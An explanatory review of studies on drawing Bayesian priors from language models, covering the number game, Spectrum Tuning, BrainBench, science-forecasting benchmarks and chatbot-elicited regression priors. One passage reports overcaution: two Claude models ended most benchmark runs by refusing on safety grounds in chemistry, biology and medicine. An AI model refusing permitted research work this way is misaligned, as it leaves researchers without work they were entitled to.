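Learning a coin's bias means estimating one number, the probability of heads. The number game, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used in a 1999 dissertation, is closer to choosing between theories. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule and judges which other numbers fit it too. If the only example is 16, the rule could be even numbers, square numbers, powers of two or numbers ending in 6, but after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly everyone says powers of two.

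Bayes's rule explains why. If the examples are random picks from the numbers that fit the rule, a rule that fits *n* numbers gives each example a probability of 1/*n*. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and 7 powers of two (counting 1). Seeing 16 is therefore about 7 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and seeing all four examples is about 2,600 times as probable. Suppose a player initially thinks "even numbers" is 20 times as likely as "powers of two". After one example, "even numbers" is still almost 3 times as likely, but after four, "powers of two" is about 130 times as likely.

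The game also shows why a prior is necessary. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" fits only four numbers, so the examples are about 9 times as probable under it as under "powers of two". Without a low prior for such an arbitrary rule, it would be judged more probable than "powers of two".

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a program that plays the game with rules written in English. It uses a different model for each part of the calculation. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model trained on source code, sees the examples and proposes up to 100 rules by completing the phrase "The number is". The same model then translates each rule into Python, and running the code shows which numbers fit. This gives the likelihood:

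p(x | rule) = (1 − ε)/n + ε/100

Here *x* is an example that fits the rule and ε is a small allowance for error. An example that doesn't fit gets ε/100.

The prior is computed separately from both steps, in one of two ways. In one version, CodeGen 350M, a small open pretrained model, scores the text of each rule. In the other, a sentence encoder called all-MiniLM-L6 turns the rule into 384 numbers, and the log of the prior is a weighted sum of them. Ellis chose the weights that made the program's final answers match those of eight people who had played the game. Ellis calls this a "tuned" prior, but it does not involve instruction tuning.

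The program predicted people's judgments fairly well with CodeGen's prior and very closely with the fitted prior. The fitted prior mattered more in a harder task about the sizes, colors and shapes of objects, for which GPT-4 proposed the rules. These rules can be worded in many ways, and CodeGen's scores depended too much on wording to be a good guide to meaning. With the fitted prior, the program explained 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. GPT-4 alone did worse on both measures.

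Scoring a theory's text with a base model may therefore give a poor prior even when the rest of the method works. Ellis corrected this by fitting weights to human judgments, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will think. Fitting the weights to biologists' judgments about dying bees would give the biologists' prior, including their mistakes.

### Base and tuned models on 90 tasks

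*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares base and tuned models on a larger scale than the work above, using more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In each task, the model has to learn from examples in the prompt what kind of answer comes next. Many tasks involve predicting a person's survey answers or preferences from their earlier ones, and others involve random draws or lists of interchangeable texts. The tasks have no correct answer that a model could recall.

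The study compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To be fair to the tuned models, it tried three prompt formats on each and kept the best. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7, which leaves one comparison unaccounted for. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chatbots for. On eight ordinary benchmarks whose questions have right answers, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. So tuned models can still use examples to work out what a task is, but they are often worse than base models at using examples to update their expectations.

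In one task, the number game, the model predicted whether a particular person had said that a number fits the rule. In another, it predicted the next in a series of short "hypotheses", which were machine-generated statements of common sense, not scientific theories. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on the actual answers (lower is better).

| Model | Version | Number game accuracy (%) | Number game loss | Hypothesis loss |
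|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 64.3 | 0.71 | 104 |
| | Tuned | 65.6 | 1.80 | 135 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 69.8 | 0.70 | 106 |
| | Tuned | 71.0 | 1.28 | 129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 62.5 | 0.86 | 106 |
| | Tuned | 67.5 | 0.77 | 112 |

The tuned models were at least as accurate as the base models on the number game, but for Gemma and Qwen their loss was about twice as high or more. Confident errors can cause this, since giving the actual answer a probability of 1% results in a loss of 4.6. Always giving "yes" and "no" 50% each would result in a loss of 0.69, slightly lower than that of any base model, though part of the base models' loss may come from probability given to other replies.

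The hypothesis losses are logarithms, so even a modest difference in loss means a large ratio between probabilities. A difference of 31 means that the tuned Gemma typically gave the actual text a probability about 30 trillion times lower than the base model did. For Llama the factor is about 400. A method that uses the probability of a text as its prior could therefore get very different priors from two versions of the same model.

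### Training on whole distributions

Sorensen and colleagues also propose a training method, Spectrum Tuning, to replace the usual post-training. Each training text describes a task and then gives many example outputs in random order. The model trains on cross-entropy loss, as in pretraining, but computed only on the outputs. A fifth of the texts omit the description, and for these the loss also excludes the first output, since the model has nothing to predict it from. Training starts from the base model and makes one pass through 38,800 texts.

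Suppose many of the texts list flips of different biased coins. For the first flip, the model has only the description, so it gets the lowest loss by assigning heads a probability equal to its average frequency over all the coins. For later flips, it does best by combining that average with the flips so far, as Bayes's rule does. The method therefore trains both the prior and the updating. Ordinary SFT usually shows the model one good answer per prompt, which teaches it much less about the range of possible answers.

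The researchers tested the result on tasks from sources they had kept out of training. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the five multiple-choice tasks.

| Model | Version | Policy opinions | Values survey | Number game | Chatbot preferences | Flight choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| | Tuned | 0.239 | 0.223 | 0.163 | 0.194 | 0.271 |
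| | Spectrum | 0.116 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| | Tuned | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.108 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| | Spectrum | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.084 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| | Tuned | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| | Spectrum | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

Ordinary tuning made calibration much worse on every task for Gemma and Qwen, but improved it on four of the five tasks for Llama. Llama 3.1 70B also lost little calibration on MMLU in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, so Meta's post-training may harm calibration less. The Llama results also come from the plain prompt, which worked best for the tuned Llama, while the tuned Gemma and Qwen did best with a detailed chat prompt.

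The Spectrum models had the best calibration in 9 of the 15 cases. Their loss was lower than the base models' on 14 of the 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied on the other. On the number game, their losses were between 0.62 and 0.64, better than always predicting 50%. Their accuracy improved in 3 comparisons, declined in 2 and tied in 10. On free text, including the written hypotheses, they mostly matched the base models.

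Spectrum-tuned models were also better at turning a description into probabilities, a task Gupta and colleagues had found base models did badly. In one test, the model reads a description of an urn with, say, 1 red, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow balls and gives the color of a random draw. On a measure of distance from the true probabilities, where 0 is perfect, Gemma scored 0.071 as a base model, 0.185 after ordinary tuning and 0.021 after Spectrum Tuning. Over seven such datasets and three model families, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 cases, tied in 10 and lost in 1. Ordinary tuning did worse than the base model in every case except Llama on the urns.

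Spectrum tuning also reduces mode collapse. When asked 100 times to name, say, a prime number or a car brand, with no examples, the Spectrum models gave about 37 different valid answers on average, compared with 12 for the instruction-tuned models and 6 for the base models. Most of the base models' answers weren't valid. With a description and three examples, the base models reached 44, close to the Spectrum models' 49.

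The main drawback of Spectrum Tuning is that it produces less capable models than instruction tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Spectrum version of Gemma got 46% right, compared with 45% for the base model and 59% for the instruction-tuned model. Spectrum Tuning also lowered Llama's accuracy at predicting flight choices from 42% to 33%, which is no better than guessing. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method would work on a frontier model.

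Training worked almost as well when it started from the tuned model instead of the base model. Averaged over all the distribution-matching tests, the distance from the target fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as with the base model. Tuning probably hadn't erased the models' information about these distributions, because such a short training run on different tasks would be unlikely to restore it.

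### Training on a Bayesian model's answers

Another approach is to calculate what a Bayesian would answer and train the model to give that answer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied two versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and is then told which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model must infer how much the user cares about each.

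One version of the model was trained on the flights the users wanted, and the other on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes's rule exactly. The program is sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds, but its recommendations are always the best the evidence allows. The version trained on them agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the flights users wanted. The original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

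This comparison favors the first version because it was scored on agreement with the program it had learned to copy. But its errors were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the third, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. The right answers are a noisy guide in early rounds because they depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed.

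Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity. They fed these estimates into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the program by 9 percentage points for the version trained on right answers, but by only 2 for the other. So the version trained on right answers had learned things about the user that it didn't fully use in its recommendations.

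Neither version is a good source of probabilities as it stands, because both put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did. This is unsurprising, since the training data gave only the program's choice in each round, not how close the decision was. Training on the program's full probabilities might fix this, but only where those probabilities can be calculated.

### From coins to theories

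A bad prior about a coin matters less as flips accumulate. Theories rarely get a hundred independent tests, so a bad prior about a theory can last for years. Several reports can also share the same evidence, as when three newspaper articles cover one survey of dead hives. A model that counted each article as a new finding would raise a prior of 0.02 for the parasite theory to 0.95 instead of 0.17.

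The likelihood is also harder to determine than in the number game, where a few lines of Python can check which numbers fit a rule. No program can calculate how often dead hives would contain the parasite if a pesticide had killed the bees. Poisoned bees might catch parasites more easily, in which case the survey might favor the parasite theory by only 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The theory's probability would then rise from 0.40 to 0.67 instead of 0.87. If a language model has to estimate both the prior and the likelihood, overconfidence can distort both.

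Many of the targets in these tests are also human opinions. A model can be perfectly calibrated about what people will say in a survey, or which numbers they think fit a rule, even if those people are wrong. Testing whether a model's probabilities are accurate about the world requires questions with factual answers that don't appear in the training text.

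## Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

The results of experiments published after a model's training ended are known, but they probably weren't in its training data. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used such experiments to build a test called BrainBench. Base models scored higher on it than neuroscientists did, and slightly higher than chatbots made from the same models.

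Any prior over theories implies a prediction about an experiment's result, although predicting a result and judging a theory are different tasks. Suppose a survey has an 80% chance of finding the parasite in most dead hives if the parasite theory is true, and an 8% chance if the pesticide theory is true. Someone whose prior for the parasite theory is 0.40 should give that finding a probability of 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.37. With a prior of 0.02, the probability should be 0.09. A model that keeps giving low probabilities to what experiments then find must have bad priors or bad likelihoods, though the results alone don't show which.

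### Choosing between two abstracts

Luo and colleagues took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists altered the results in 200 of them and left the background and methods unchanged. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases", then adjust the other sentences to keep the abstract coherent. GPT-4 altered another 100 abstracts in the same way.

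A model reads the two versions separately, and its choice is the one with the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of *n* tokens with total probability *P*, it is

PPL = P^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if eight tokens were equally likely.

The 15 models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from those who rated their own expertise highest raised the human figure to 66.2%. The neuroscientists worked from memory, because Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted looking things up. Experts who could consult the literature would presumably do better.

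The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the altered sentences, and it also fell when the surrounding text came from other abstracts in the same subfield. So they were using the background and methods of the particular study, not just detecting clumsy edits. But scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and may frame the question to suit it. A model could use that framing, which wouldn't be available to anyone who wants a prior before the experiment.

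### Checks for memorization

According to Luo and colleagues, the pretraining data for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ended in 2022, before any of the abstracts came out. Preprints of some papers could have appeared earlier. If the models had learned from these preprints, abstracts from early 2023 should have been easier for them than later ones, but the correlation between date and difficulty was practically zero in the three largest models.

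Another check compared each text's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. The check is weak for scientific papers, though, because scores for articles that a model had trained on overlapped heavily with those for articles it had not. It probably can't detect a paper that appeared only once in the training data.

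A more convincing check used small models trained from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, excluding preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. A model with 124 million parameters got 63% right, about the same as the experts, and one with 774 million got 72%.

### The gap between base and chat versions

Six of the models had both a base version and a chat or instruct version: Falcon at two sizes, Llama 2 at three, and Mistral 7B. The base versions were about 3 percentage points more accurate on average, with a 95% interval of 2 to 4 points. They also did better on the pairs that GPT-4 wrote. The base version of TinyLlama, a smaller model, scored 70.5%, compared with 65.5% for its chat version.

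The three-point gap is only six abstracts out of 200. The interval reflects how much the gap varied between the six pairs of models, not how much it might change with a different set of abstracts. If two versions of a model disagreed on 20 abstracts, chance would give one of them a lead of six or more about a quarter of the time. The six comparisons also aren't independent, because abstracts that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for the others (the average correlation was 0.75). The small gap is probably real, since it appeared again on new pairs, but every chat version still beat the experts.

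Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders its scientific inference, but they didn't test this. They did show that further training isn't harmful in itself. When they trained Mistral 7B on another 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, its accuracy rose by 3 points, about as much as chat training had lowered the other models' accuracy.

Scoring by perplexity may also favor base models, because pretraining directly lowers perplexity on text such as journal abstracts, while post-training moves the model towards the way an assistant writes. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk in its own comparison, which gave base and tuned models the same text-completion prompts, and therefore retests 21 tuned models with questions in each model's usual chat format. In BrainBench, the chat versions got their own prompt templates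 where appropriate, so the gap between base and chat versions may combine the effects of new weights and a new prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects in their exam tests.

However, the two abstracts in a pair are nearly identical, so if tuning raises a model's perplexity on journal prose, it should do so for both, and much of the effect should cancel out. An experiment by Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* supports this. They trained small models on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity than the ones trained on normal text, yet they chose the right abstract at least as often. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar accuracy for models trained on papers with the tokens reversed.

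A model can therefore assign lower probabilities to abstracts overall without getting worse at telling the real one from the altered one. But the test could still be biased against tuned models, because post-training could change the probabilities of the two results by different amounts. A fairer test would use the best method for each version, perhaps perplexity for the base model and a direct question for the tuned one. Luo and colleagues consider direct questions less reliable, but tuned models usually did better than base models on the multiple-choice exams. BrainBench is good evidence for using a base model to score text, but weaker evidence that base models are better at predicting experiments.

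### Turning perplexity into odds

Luo and colleagues describe the models as calibrated. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, divided them into 20 bins and found that accuracy rose with the difference in every model. This shows only that the models were right more often when they were more confident. They could still be overconfident.

The probabilities that the perplexities imply are easy to calculate. A text of *n* tokens has a probability of PPL^(−n), so for two versions of equal length, the odds in favor of the one with the lower perplexity are

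odds = (higher PPL / lower PPL)ⁿ

If two 250-token versions of an abstract had perplexities of 8.0 and 8.1, the odds in favor of the first would be (8.1/8.0)²⁵⁰, or about 22 to 1. This small difference in perplexity would give the first version a probability of 96%. If the second perplexity were 8.3, the odds would be almost 10,000 to 1.

The average model was right 81% of the time. The perplexities would have to be about 8.00 and 8.05 to give odds that match this accuracy. Unless most of the real differences are that small, the text probabilities are far too overconfident to take at face value, even in a base model. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on short answers grouped by meaning, but an abstract is much longer, and its score also depends on wording unrelated to the result.

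*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that replacing words in 1,000 abstracts with synonyms typically changed perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. This effect of wording is small compared with the differences between papers, but it could still be larger than the 0.1 difference that produces odds of 22 to 1. Perplexity still seems related to how surprising a finding is. The findings that *Chemical & Engineering News* picked as the most fascinating of 2024 had average perplexities in about the top 16% to 18%.

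A perplexity difference can still yield a usable probability if one first checks how often the model is right at differences of that size. If it is right on 80% of pairs with a difference of about 0.1, the odds for the next such pair should be 4 to 1 instead of 22 to 1. Like fitting a temperature, this correction requires pairs with known answers, and a correction fitted to neuroscience abstracts might not work for hypotheses about bees.

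### Adding a person's judgment

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used this kind of correction to combine models with people. They gave each judge's answer a score whose sign depended on which abstract the judge chose and whose size depended on the judge's confidence. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each judge's score and added the weighted scores to get the log odds.

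Suppose the model's score gives odds of 4 to 1 for one abstract and the expert's gives 1.5 to 1 for the other. The combined odds are 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so the probability that the model's choice is correct falls from 80% to 73%.

Yáñez and colleagues used the 100 pairs that GPT-4 wrote, on which the models had a smaller lead over people. Adding a human to a team of one or more models always improved its accuracy, and a human helped a model more than a second model did. Different abstracts are difficult for people and for models, so they can correct some of each other's errors. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the choices, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

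All three models in this experiment were chat versions of Llama 2. Their perplexity differences were still informative after post-training, but needed rescaling before they could be used as probabilities.

### Current models on new experiments

The models tested on BrainBench date from 2022 and 2023. More recent tests mostly use reasoning models and other tuned models, and the tests' questions are harder than a choice between two abstracts.

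*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and experts got about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20%, regardless of how confident they said they were or how predictable they rated the result.

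This looks like the opposite of the BrainBench result, where accuracy was higher when perplexity differences were larger. However, the two benchmarks use different questions and measure confidence differently, since SciPredict relies on numbers that the models write out.

Models also seem to be better at comparing possibilities than at judging one possibility alone. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, and none of the six models did better than 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. This is fairly encouraging for anyone weighing rival theories, who mainly needs the odds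 between them, but it is a problem if the list might leave out the true theory. Kadavath and colleagues found the same weakness in the base models they tested.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, come closest to testing the calculation that priors are used for, which is updating the probability of a hypothesis on evidence. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a particular gene's activity in a particular line of cancer cells, along with up to 16 related experimental results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so about 75% of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

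The models' main fault was giving probabilities that were too low. Igoe and colleagues had balanced the test so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, but true and false hypotheses were much less evenly split in the experiments they drew on. If most hypotheses of this kind are false, a low prior might be sensible in a laboratory and wrong only on the test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. The models also tended to overreact to new results, which a better prior wouldn't fix.

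*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the only test that used unpublished results. Agents had web access, a GPU and up to eight hours to rank the outcomes of laboratory experiments, for example which antibody variant would bind best. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best average score was 0.478, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 setups did significantly better than chance.

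The agents' rankings on the published tasks agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). If several chatbots agreed about what is killing the bees, their agreement would therefore be weak evidence that they were right. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A refusal provides no prior for any theory, so it loses more than mode collapse, which can make a theory disappear from a tuned model's answers.

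More reasoning may not help much. Luo and colleagues guessed in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't improve predictions in neuroscience, because these depend on many weak signals instead of a chain of deductions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey that lists BrainBench, found no work on how the length of a model's reasoning affects its results. Tu and colleagues have since found that GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort but scored no higher.

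Tuned models do better on questions about world events, though outside forecasts are still hard to beat. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus but did worse than experts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares forecasts on 4,974 questions. The best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the 0.076 of a calibrated outside forecast. Combining models with the outside forecast improved the score to 0.073.

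### Direct comparisons of base and tuned forecasts

Most of these tests can't show what post-training does, because they don't compare a base model with its tuned version. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) made that comparison in *Is Capability a Liability?*, using Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models were given the early, rising part of 100 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and forecast how many new cases there would be later. Each epidemic eventually peaked and declined. The simulations were new, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

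The researchers scored each model's full forecast distribution, using a measure that extends the Brier score to quantities. On the longest forecasts, post-training increased the error at least tenfold for 41% of the epidemics with the smaller model and 63% with the larger one. It did not have this effect on a control set of series that grew linearly and didn't crash. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

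In tests of many models, the more capable ones made larger errors of this kind because they extended the growth too far and set the upper end of their range too high. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no questions about a single threshold did not reveal this problem, so a tuned model could look well calibrated on ordinary forecasting questions and still give too little probability to a sudden break in a trend.

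Base models also predict how people behave in experiments better than tuned models do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in behavioral studies. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted the responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The tuned models' top guesses were also less accurate, so excessive certainty can't be the only reason. The gap was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

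Whether base or tuned models better predict human decisions depends on the task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better than its tuned counterpart almost ten times as often as the reverse. Tuned models did better on one-shot textbook games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards what people should do according to theory, which helps only when people behave that way.

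If something similar happens with scientific hypotheses, tuned models would have better priors than base models when the textbook account is right, and worse priors when it is wrong. None of these studies tested this.

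## Numerical priors stated by chat models

Most people who want a prior from a language model ask a chatbot for numbers rather than scoring abstracts with a base model. Statisticians have started doing this in real analyses, usually for a regression, which predicts an outcome from several measured features.

Suppose a researcher has data from 20 apiaries and wants to predict how many bees die in each from the levels of pesticide and parasites. A regression gives each feature a coefficient, the change in predicted deaths when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If everything is measured in standard deviations, a pesticide coefficient of 0.5 means one standard deviation more pesticide raises predicted deaths by half a standard deviation. Twenty apiaries are too few to estimate the coefficients well, so a good prior could help a lot.

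The prior for a coefficient is usually a normal distribution with a mean (the best guess) and a spread (its standard deviation). If the features are uncorrelated, the posterior mean is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate from the data, each weighted by one over its squared spread. The prior's spread therefore largely determines whether the data can correct a bad guess. If a chatbot gives the pesticide coefficient a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, and the estimate from the data is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, the weights are 100 and 25, so the posterior mean is 0.42. With a prior spread of 0.4, the posterior mean would be 0.18.

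In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked chatbots for these two numbers with 100 rephrasings of one prompt and combined the 100 normal distributions into a single prior. One of their datasets was private, so the models can't have memorized it. It contained home sensor readings from 78 people in a dementia care study, and the task was to detect urinary tract infections. With the chatbots' priors, the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labeled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than without those priors.

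"Without them" meant a prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every coefficient, which is easy to beat.

### A test against stronger priors

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to act as an expert statistician and give a mean, a spread and a one-sentence reason for each regression coefficient. They then fitted regressions to 100 small random samples from each dataset and measured the error on the remaining data.

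The standard priors in the comparison all had a mean of zero but differed in how they set the spread. Some fixed it in advance, and others chose it from the data, using either one spread for all coefficients or a separate one for each. The table compares the chatbot's prior with the best standard prior on each dataset, using samples of 20. Gemini supplied the chatbot prior for the New York data, and Claude supplied the others.

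| Dataset | Error with best standard prior | Error with chatbot's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York home sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, simulated outcomes | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real outcomes | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25.1% |

The chat models' priors helped clearly on one dataset and marginally on two, and hurt on the fourth. The gains also shrank quickly with more data. On the New York data, the improvement fell from 2.2% with 50 sales to zero with 100.

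On the diabetes data, the benefit of Claude's prior depends heavily on the baseline. The prior used in *AutoElicit*, with mean 0 and spread 1, had an error of 0.972, and Claude's prior reduces that by 13%. But a prior centered on zero, with a narrower spread fitted to the data, achieves almost all of that reduction without a language model.

Claude's prior did badly on the real California housing data because of a few extreme test points. On points within the range of the training data, it had the lowest error of all. It is therefore preferable for predictions about typical houses, but not where a huge error would be unacceptable.

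Zou and Liu also tested Gemini, but no other model, on 18 further datasets picked by a fixed rule. Its priors reduced the error on six datasets by 2% to 7%, increased it on four by 9% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. The 57% increase was on a simulated pollen dataset whose description didn't match how the numbers had been generated.

### Where the numbers come from

To find out what the chatbots were relying on, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and Gemini gave means at or near zero. This is sensible, and it shows that the benefit came from the names.

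When the prompt forbade zero as a default, the first coefficient Gemini gave was always positive, the second was negative 94% of the time, and the third was positive 95% of the time, regardless of the dataset. The signs were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. A chatbot required to give a probability for a theory it knows nothing about may well produce a similarly uninformed number, which would look no different from an informed one.

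Hiding the names can't show whether a model's prior comes from knowledge of the subject or memorization of the dataset. The New York data help separate the two because all 1,434 sales took place between May 20 and June 30, 2026, after the models' training data ended. Gemini's prior did best on these data, and that result can't have come from memorized rows. It could still have come from a learned pattern, that larger homes cost more, but a prior should contain that kind of knowledge.

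In another test, the right coefficients followed from a formula that the prompt didn't mention, such as the one for the pressure drop in a pipe. Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but its sizes for the relevant coefficients were inaccurate.

Some of the errors in size arose because the chatbots tended to report how strongly a feature correlates with the outcome on its own, while a regression coefficient holds the other features fixed. Suppose parasites kill the bees, pesticides do nothing, and apiaries near sprayed fields happen to have more parasites. Pesticide levels then correlate with deaths, and a chatbot would probably give them a positive coefficient, although the right one is zero. This is a serious fault in a prior meant to help choose between the two theories. Giving Gemini the correlations between the features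 and explicitly asking it to hold the other features fixed barely helped.

### Why twenty answers are no better than one

In Zou and Liu's tests, averaging 20 answers from Gemini brought its prior means no closer to the true coefficients than a single answer did. On the California data with simulated outcomes, the distance was 1.15 with one answer and 1.16 with the average of 20. On the diabetes data, it was 0.72 both times. If the errors had been independent from one answer to the next, averaging 20 answers would have made the typical error about 4.5 times smaller (the square root of 20).

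Averaging failed because the answers had similar errors, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 whether the answers came from repeating the prompt, rephrasing it or asking the other company's model. If 20 errors of equal size have a correlation of 0.95, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 2%. Combining 60 answers to 20 paraphrases, much as *AutoElicit* does, made the means slightly better on the diabetes data and worse on the California and New York data.

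Averaging is harmless if the final prior stays as wide as the individual answers. The danger comes from treating each answer as new evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives a coefficient the means *m*₁ to *m*_K in *K* answers, always with the spread *s*. If the errors are independent, the right way to combine the answers is to multiply the *K* distributions together, which gives

mean = (m₁ + … + m_K)/K

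spread = s/√K

Zou and Liu's theorem covers the case where all the answers also share a bias *b*. The average then approaches the true value plus *b*, while the spread keeps shrinking towards zero, so with enough answers the resulting interval is certain to miss the true value.

For example, suppose the true coefficient is 0.1 and the chatbot answers 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 every time. The 95% interval from one answer runs from −0.09 to 0.69 and contains the true value. Combining 20 answers as if they were independent reduces the standard deviation to 0.045, and the interval then runs from 0.21 to 0.39. The repeated answers add no information, but the interval now excludes the true value.

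The same thing happened with Gemini's real answers. On the diabetes data, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true coefficients contained 76% with one answer and 10% with 20 answers. On the simulated California data, the percentage fell from 42% to zero.

Combining repeated answers doesn't create false confidence if the combined prior's mean is the average of their means and its variance is their average variance plus the variance between their means. *AutoElicit*'s mixture works in much this way, so its 100 rephrasings add computation but not false confidence. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) multiplies the priors of several AI agents, but with weights that add up to 1. Twenty identical answers therefore have the same spread as one, and the problem shown by the theorem doesn't arise.

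Combining answers cannot remove a bias that they all share, because the bias can't be detected from the answers alone. Agreement between Claude and Gemini about the bees would therefore be weak evidence that they are right, as agreement between AI agents was in the forecasting tests by Tu and colleagues.

### Letting the data set the spread

A wrong mean does limited damage if the spread is wide enough. For uncorrelated features, Zou and Liu give the condition under which a prior is at least as good, on average, as no prior at all:

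n × (δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

Here *n* is the number of data points, δ is the error in the prior's mean, τ is its spread and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. In the apiary example, σ² is 0.8. If the chatbot's mean is off by 0.5 and its spread is 0.4, the left side is negative and the prior helps at any sample size. If the spread is 0.1 instead, the prior does harm once there are four or more apiaries.

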